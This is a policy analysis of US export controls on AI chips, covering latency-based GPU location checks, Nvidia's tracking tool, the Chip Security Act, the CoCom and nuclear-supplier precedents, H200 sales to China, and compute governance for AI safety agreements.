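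Tens of thousands therefore seems a fairly safe estimate of the total, and hundreds of thousands is plausible. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips remain outside China.

### What a signal's travel time can show

A government could get better figures if chips reported where they were. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since the signal had to go both ways:

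maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Johor after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The nearest part of China's Hainan province is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, however the network was set up.

A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres from the landmark, and a circle of that radius includes both Hainan and Johor. Even a nearby chip can reply slowly, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, cables seldom run straight, and busy equipment adds delays. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is close to a landmark, but cannot prove that it is far away. Adding landmarks narrows the possible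 area, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. Honest operators would also want a landmark nearby, so that a slow connection did not put them under suspicion.

The method is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one building from the next. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since any other device with the key could respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. It may be broken, in storage or in another country, so a missing response is a reason to send an inspector.

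A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Johor would pass the location test even if a company in Shenzhen used it all day. To enforce the remote access rule, officials would still need the operator's customer records.

### Nvidia's measures of November 2026

Nvidia already had software, Fleet Intelligence, that customers could use to monitor the location, power use and temperature of their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as opt-in when Nvidia first presented it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it to support BIS audits.

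Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses data reported by servers and communication delays to check whether chips are at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) explains that the tool is free and open source, and uses cryptography to verify a GPU's identity. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to apply the US remote access rule worldwide.

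The US cannot enforce its chip rules through a Malaysian court, but Nvidia can stop selling to a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur that refuses to run the monitoring tool. But Nvidia's requirement does not cover American cloud companies, or a Malaysian bank that buys servers for its own use. So far, the tool monitors only slightly more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number planned for Reliance's site at Jamnagar.

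BIS has not promised to license buyers more quickly if they use the tool. Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt it if that helped get customers approved. Without that benefit, honest neoclouds will bear the cost of the checks and still wait for a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement: within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require exported chips covered by the law to have a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether someone has diverted them.

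The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism from several options, including inspections, statements from companies and location checks over a network. Requiring only statements would change little in Malaysia, while location checks might require every covered GPU to respond to a check when it came online. The bill's wording also covers chips that change hands within a foreign country, so it could apply in India, where buyers currently face no destination-based licence requirement.

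Rehman, who is not a lawyer, criticizes the bill on two points. It describes its inspections as "periodic", which could give an operator time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. It also gives the department a year to act, which is a long time in AI. The first criticism seems right because sampling depends heavily on surprise, but the department could fix that in its own rules. It could also act before the deadline.

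The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Two weeks later, the company made its own tool compulsory for some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

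The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for that package. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. IANS reported that the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, also wanted restrictions in the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the measures have a good chance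 of becoming law, but negotiators could still change the details.

### Sovereignty and security objections

Johari's complaint was partly about fairness. Malaysia did not write the US rules, and American companies keep the most useful records, yet Washington may punish the whole country if enforcement fails. The American reply is that Malaysia earns a great deal from data centres full of US chips and promised in its 2025 trade agreement to cooperate on export controls. Both points are reasonable, but Malaysia's cooperation will help BIS little if Malaysian officials do not know which buildings to visit, so Washington also has an interest in sharing what it knows.

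Companies object to being treated as suspects because of where they are. Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" and said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Location checks could help by letting BIS judge each company by its own chips. So far, though, Nvidia's checks come on top of BIS's country-wide licensing.

The security objection is more serious. A health ministry or an intelligence agency may not want a foreign company to know how many GPUs it has, where they are and how heavily it uses them. It may also fear that a chip that can send data to the United States could one day be controlled from there. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch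 feature in exported chips* (2025).

Supporters of location checks can answer much of this. A chip can sign a random number without revealing what it is computing, and this process doesn't let anyone switch the chip off. The bill as introduced did not require kill switches. Fleet Intelligence's code is open, so a government's engineers can examine what the tool sends, though not everything that happens inside the chip. Sensitive users could ask for inspections instead of location checks.

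These answers would not work for the stricter bill that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would introduce in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could connect only after someone had verified it. If an American agency or company could refuse to renew the licence, it could shut down chips a country had already paid for. At present, India's 38,000 public GPUs would keep working if the United States stopped all new shipments. Under an operating licence they might not, and India would lose the main protection it gets from owning chips rather than renting them.

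A host government could accept location checks on condition that it gets the results too. Malaysia could require neoclouds to send the trade ministry the same reports they prepare for BIS, and could run some of the landmark servers itself. It would then have much of the list Johari asked for, and would depend less on Washington's account when BIS accused a Malaysian company of diversion.

India could start tracking its AI chips before anyone accuses it of allowing their diversion. The government already knows which companies supply its public GPUs and which projects use them. It could add the chips' serial numbers and locations to its records, then ask Reliance and other large private buyers for the same information as their chips arrive. If an Indian distributor were later caught sending servers to Russia or China, New Delhi could show BIS where the rest of the country's chips were.

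## Judging whether chip controls will hold

Keeping good records will protect India only if BIS treats cooperative countries better than uncooperative ones. The same goes for every government whose help Washington needs. If Malaysia expects the same treatment whether or not it polices its data centres, it has little reason to pay for inspectors. Whether the controls hold therefore depends on what importers expect to gain by complying, as well as on how much Washington can hurt them.

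Here, controls "hold" if the countries that host American chips keep applying the rules. This is separate from whether the rules slow China down, because China could still catch up with its own chips even if every host complied.

### Five questions about any control system

1. **Is there another supplier?** It has to offer comparable chips, in the quantity the country needs, within a year or two.
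2. **Do hosts gain from complying?** Weigh the chips and investment that come with compliance against the customers the country has to turn away. Count local companies' gains separately from those of American companies operating there.
3. **Can anyone see a breach?** Ask who would notice if 1,000 GPUs left the country, and how long it would take.
4. **Do the rules stay put?** What matters most is how often they have changed for countries that were keeping to them.
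5. **Do the leading suppliers agree?** If one sells what another withholds, the host loses little by ignoring the stricter one.

A simple model shows how the answers fit together. Suppose access to American chips is worth A to a country. If the country complies with US rules, it has a chance p of keeping that access. If it doesn't, the chance is q, which is more than zero because Washington may not notice or may decide to overlook it. B is what the country gives up by complying: the cost of enforcement plus whatever it could have earned by ignoring the rules, such as rent from Chinese customers. The country complies if:

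(p − q) × A > B

Take A = 100, q = 0.5 and B = 30. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If a country that complies has a 90% chance of keeping its access, compliance pays:

(0.9 − 0.5) × 100 = 40

If the chance is only 75%, it doesn't:

(0.75 − 0.5) × 100 = 25

The country switches between cooperating and not cooperating at p = 0.8. Washington could therefore lose the country's cooperation by becoming less reliable towards countries that follow the rules, even if its punishments stayed just as harsh.

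If a second supplier could replace 30 of the 100, only 70 would be at stake, and the gain from complying would fall to 28 even at p = 0.9. Better inspections lower q. With all 100 at stake and q at 0.4, the gain would be 35 even at p = 0.75, so the country would comply.

Unpredictable rules do no damage in this model if they affect all countries equally. If p and q both fall by 0.15, for example, the gap between them stays the same. Rule changes do damage when they hurt countries that comply or reward countries that don't.

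The model leaves out partial compliance, although governments rarely choose between full compliance and none. Malaysia, for example, has announced that it will comply while knowing little about who imports its chips. The model also represents each country as a single decision-maker, although a data centre owner may profit from a breach that makes the whole country lose access. It omits pride and domestic politics, which can make a government refuse a demand even when accepting would benefit the country. Finally, it treats each country separately, although Washington can punish one country for ignoring its rules much more easily than ten at once, so q rises for every country as more stop complying.

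### CoCom, the Western controls of the Cold War

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994 and had 17 members by the end.

On paper CoCom was very weak. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it. Any member could legally ignore its decisions. It had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and no computer system before 1976. The Battle Act, a 1951 US law, threatened to cut off aid to countries that let strategic goods through, but no president used it to end an ally's aid.

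Most allies complied anyway. They feared the Soviet army and relied on American protection, so they valued their relationship with the United States far more than sales of the banned goods. They also traded little with the Soviet bloc, so they gave up little by complying. CoCom could add an item to its lists only by unanimous agreement, so no member had to enforce a ban it had voted against. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* likewise traces American influence partly to the allies' trust in US security guarantees and in the legitimacy of shared institutions.

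CoCom's members complied much less willingly when the United States wanted more than they had agreed to. From the Korean War onwards, they applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the stricter list in 1957, other members followed, and the United States tolerated this.

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* argues that CoCom's effectiveness varied mainly with American leadership. The allies cooperated most when Washington limited the lists to goods of real military value and held its own exporters to the same standard, and least when it tried to damage the Soviet economy in general or exempted its own companies. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked CoCom for more exceptions than any other member, and the others became less strict too.

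Fear of the Soviet Union, rather than American leadership, could explain much of the cooperation. But that fear hardly changed between January and June 1982, when the same allies reacted in opposite ways to two American requests.

#### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the CoCom allies agreed to stop granting exceptions for items under the general embargo. In January 1982, at President Reagan's urging, CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. According to the US National Academies, the ministers reaffirmed CoCom's strategic aims and began a comprehensive review.

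The other request concerned a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply its turbines and compressors, and many of the turbines needed parts made by General Electric or its licensees. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences.

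The British and French governments ordered their companies to ignore Reagan. Europe was in recession and wanted the work and the gas. European leaders also pointed out that Reagan had ended the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. The United States punished several of the European companies, then lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than joint studies of East-West trade. Soviet gas reached France through the new route in 1984.

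The pipeline ban was never a CoCom measure, and the dispute did not break up CoCom. In the model, the ban raised B enormously without raising p, since a French company that gave up its contract got nothing for doing so. Reagan claimed authority over goods made in Europe because of the American technology in them, as BIS does now with chips made in Taiwan.

#### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the next crisis, companies broke rules that everyone had accepted. From 1981, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the electronics to control them. The exporters told their governments that the machines were simpler models, which CoCom allowed. The Soviet navy could use the advanced machines to make quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) dates the American discovery of the new propellers to 1987, about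 six years after the sales began.

CoCom had a dozen staff and depended on national officials who believed what exporters wrote on a form, so it could not have caught this deal. When an employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom about it in 1985, Toshiba Machine denied the story to the Japanese government. The companies therefore had a high chance of getting away with it.

The US Congress responded by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan reacted by toughening penalties and adding inspectors. Nearly three years after the scandal broke, the National Academies found Tokyo committed to a "far more rigorous and visible" system than ever before. One well-publicised punishment had greatly lowered q, but it had also caused a bitter quarrel with an ally.

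It is hard to say how well CoCom worked against the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno cite the official who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. They think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology may have mattered more, and China doesn't have that problem.

Lind and Mastanduno also expect today's controls to be harder to maintain than CoCom was. Control lists tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives more companies a reason to cheat. America's partners also have far more trade to lose with China than they ever had with the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno call the consensus among these partners "narrow and fragile". But the supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than the supply of machine tools was. A Soviet buyer refused in one country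 in the 1980s could try a dozen others, while a buyer of advanced GPUs has very few other suppliers to try.

### India and the supplier groups

India's experience with nuclear and missile technology is a better guide than CoCom to how a country can come to support export controls that once restricted it, because CoCom's members were already allies.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under international inspection. India would not open its weapons sites, so it could buy very little. In 1987 seven rich countries set up a similar group for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. India was not a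 member, and the missile controls were the background to the American sanctions over its rocket engine.

For roughly 30 years, India could not have gained normal access through good behavior unless it gave up its weapons. In the model's terms, p was close to q, so the suppliers had little influence over what India did. India still exported almost no nuclear technology to other would-be nuclear powers, for reasons of its own that the model leaves out.

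The United States changed the terms in 2005 by offering India civil nuclear trade. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection, keep to its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with the suppliers' lists. In September 2008, the NSG exempted India from the rule on full inspection. India joined the missile group in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. The United States also moved India into its favoured export group in 2018.

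India has still not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which admits members by consensus. China objects that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India got most of the practical benefits of membership in 2008, but it has no vote on the group's rules.

India strengthened its controls when it could see what it would get in return, and the suppliers kept their commitments after governments changed in Washington and New Delhi. An Indian official could reasonably ask for a similar arrangement on chips, but there is no group for India to join. BIS writes the chip rules alone, and Wassenaar, which replaced CoCom, cannot easily take over that role. Lind and Mastanduno note that Wassenaar names no target countries and that its 42 members include Russia. Because it works by consensus, Russia could block any new control aimed at China.

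### Rule changes that fall on countries that comply

| Question | CoCom in the 1980s | AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another supplier? | Few, mostly inside CoCom | Huawei, with fewer and weaker chips |
| Do hosts gain? | Yes, mainly protection | Yes, but American companies gain more than local ones |
| Can breaches be seen? | Seldom | Seldom, though records are improving |
| Do the rules stay put? | The shared lists changed slowly | No |
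| Do suppliers agree? | Usually, since each had a veto | The US decides alone on chips and presses allies on tools |

The fourth of these answers for AI chips should worry Washington most. Harithas noted for CSIS that the US rules had already grown by many hundreds of pages in 30 months before Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, calls this volatility a strategic risk in itself for a country trying to build up AI over many years.

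In the model, frequent rule changes don't have to weaken compliance if they treat countries according to how they behave. The November 2026 rule mostly did not do this. Singapore had charged people with fraud over diverted servers, while Malaysia could not say who was importing chips, yet BIS put both on the same list. A Singaporean minister could reasonably conclude that the prosecutions had made little difference to how BIS treated Singapore.

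The UAE is the best evidence on the other side. It received a licence exemption after years of concessions. Its help in a war makes it an unusual case, but it shows that cooperation can be rewarded.

A licence requirement is also less restrictive than a refusal. If BIS approves Singaporean applications within weeks and leaves Malaysian ones waiting for months, it will restore much of the gap between p and q. Each country's approval times will therefore be a better sign of the system's health than the list. BIS would help its case by publishing them.

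Uncertainty also costs hosts money before any rule takes effect. On 13 November, shortly before BIS released the new rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Even a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers could have lost its loan.

Congress may change the rules again. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The committee advanced the MATCH Act in April, and its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) presents the act as a way to align allied controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments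 would face pressure similar to what Washington put on its allies in 1982 over a Soviet gas pipeline, although chipmaking machines have a much clearer military use than the pipeline did.

### Selling H200s to China

The hardest American decision to explain to partners is the one to allow H200 sales to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. Its conditions include that an American laboratory must test each shipment and that a product's sales to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. Baker McKenzie explains that the chips incur a 25% duty when they pass through the United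 States on their way to China.

CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies in about six months. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes the records, which a House committee released on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD got approval for a combined 272,000, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some recipients joined that list only after the department had approved their chips.

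The Biden administration had planned to let India import about 50,000 H100s in three years. The approvals for China came to nearly 18 times as many chips:

879,868 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 17.6

The January rule also treated Chinese companies better at home than abroad. Tencent could apply to install H200s in Shenzhen and get a case-by-case review. If a Tencent subsidiary applied to install the same chips in a data centre in Johor, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Malaysia would have gained jobs and tax revenue from that data centre, and its officials could have inspected it, which American officials can rarely do in Shenzhen.

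In Washington's defence, selling China older chips while closing off the newer ones is at least coherent. BIS has never allowed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into China, but Chinese companies could rent them in South-East Asia without the tests, conditions and limit that applied to the H200 sales. An analyst quoted by Inquisitr noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

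Few of the approved chips may have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The policy therefore helped China's AI companies less than the headline figure suggests, and much of the damage to American credibility came from chips that were never delivered.

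That damage is real, because the approvals suggest that a rival with enough bargaining power can get chips without complying. In the model, they raise other governments' estimate of q. They also resemble the American grain sales of 1982 and the exceptions of the 1970s. Washington expects Malaysia to turn away Chinese customers in the name of US security, yet it collects a quarter of the price when Nvidia sells to the same customers. Mastanduno argues that allies become less strict when the leader exempts itself, and there is no obvious reason importers would be different.

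Even so, the controls will probably hold for the next few years, because A is so large and Huawei cannot supply a replacement. Open defiance is therefore unlikely. A more plausible danger is that governments will announce their support but send few inspectors and investigate slowly. U.S. officials would find it hard to tell whether this was deliberate or due to a lack of staff.

### From trade controls to safety agreements

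Some researchers want to use AI chips to make AI safer, an approach called compute governance. Training a powerful model takes thousands of chips, which are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so governments can count them far more easily than programmers or copies of software. One proposal is a chip registry, which would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, much as countries register aircraft. A more ambitious proposal is a verified slowdown, in which governments agree to limit the training of the most powerful models and check that the others comply.

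Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described in 2023 how such checks might work. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account of its training. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Importing countries would have a role in this tracking.

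A rough calculation shows how large a hidden stock would have to be. The AI Diffusion Rule treated 10^26 operations as the mark of a very powerful model. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the number of chips needed is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

India's public stock of 38,000 GPUs would be just about enough if they were all H100s in one well-connected cluster. A fraction of the chips that smugglers may already have taken to China would also be enough. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore leave a large gap if nobody could account for the chips in Johor, Abu Dhabi or Jamnagar. As training methods improve, developers will need fewer chips for the same result, and smaller sites will begin to matter.

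#### The case that controls prepare the ground

The first view is that export controls produce the information these agreements need. Before 2026 nobody had a good reason to list the AI chips in Malaysia. On 12 November, with Malaysia under American scrutiny over diversion, its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A safety inspector would need much the same information. Similarly, the House committee could publish the names of buyers and the number of chips only because companies had applied to BIS for licences to export to China.

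Nuclear history supports this view. Suppliers made inspection a condition of sale, and many countries accepted inspectors because they wanted reactors. India opened 14 reactors to inspectors that way. Chip suppliers could similarly require buyers to register their chips before selling to them. A country that had registered its chips for trade reasons would then have less to do if a safety agreement came later.

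Japan after the Toshiba scandal is another encouraging example. It built a more rigorous control system because of a dispute with Washington and kept the system after the dispute subsided.

#### The case that controls spend the trust

The opposite view is that governments won't give sensitive information to a system they see as serving one side. American politicians have given them reason to be suspicious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, on the bill to verify where exported chips are: "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." If a government in Jakarta hears location checks described this way, it will struggle to believe that the next request for the same data is about safety.

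The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and prefers to treat AI as a general-purpose technology. It also wants India to resist any coalition that restricts the release of open-source models. But it sees the lack of credible rules for using AI as a danger that neither the United States nor China has addressed. India might therefore accept limits that bind both powers but refuse those that mainly keep other countries behind.

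Controls can also make it harder to track AI chips in China. When Huawei sells a chip in place of one of Nvidia's, that chip doesn't appear in American sales records. A registry that covered only American chips would become less useful as Huawei's share grew, and adding the other chips would require Beijing's agreement.

How much this lost trust matters depends partly on timing. Harithas accepted that Washington might think alienating the middle tier was worthwhile if it expected human-level AI in only two or three years. But a short timescale would also make the lost trust matter more for a safety agreement, because governments would have to rely more on whatever records and goodwill already exist.

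Both views are partly right. Trade controls produce lists of chips, but governments still have to be willing to share the lists with other countries and act on them. The nuclear system dealt with this by having supplier countries decide what to sell and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has members from all over the world, do the inspecting. For chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security does both. An Indian or Brazilian government could accept an international inspector more easily than an American one, particularly if the inspector also visited data centres in the United States and China.

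A safety agreement would also require more of a host than the present rules do, because the host might have to limit its own AI companies as well as its Chinese customers. If that raised B in the example from 30 to 45, with A and q unchanged, the country would comply only if p were above 0.95. The United States could raise p by promising continued support for installed chips to every host that registers its chips. India could seek this promise for itself, but the United States could offer it to all such hosts now, without relaxing any limit on China.
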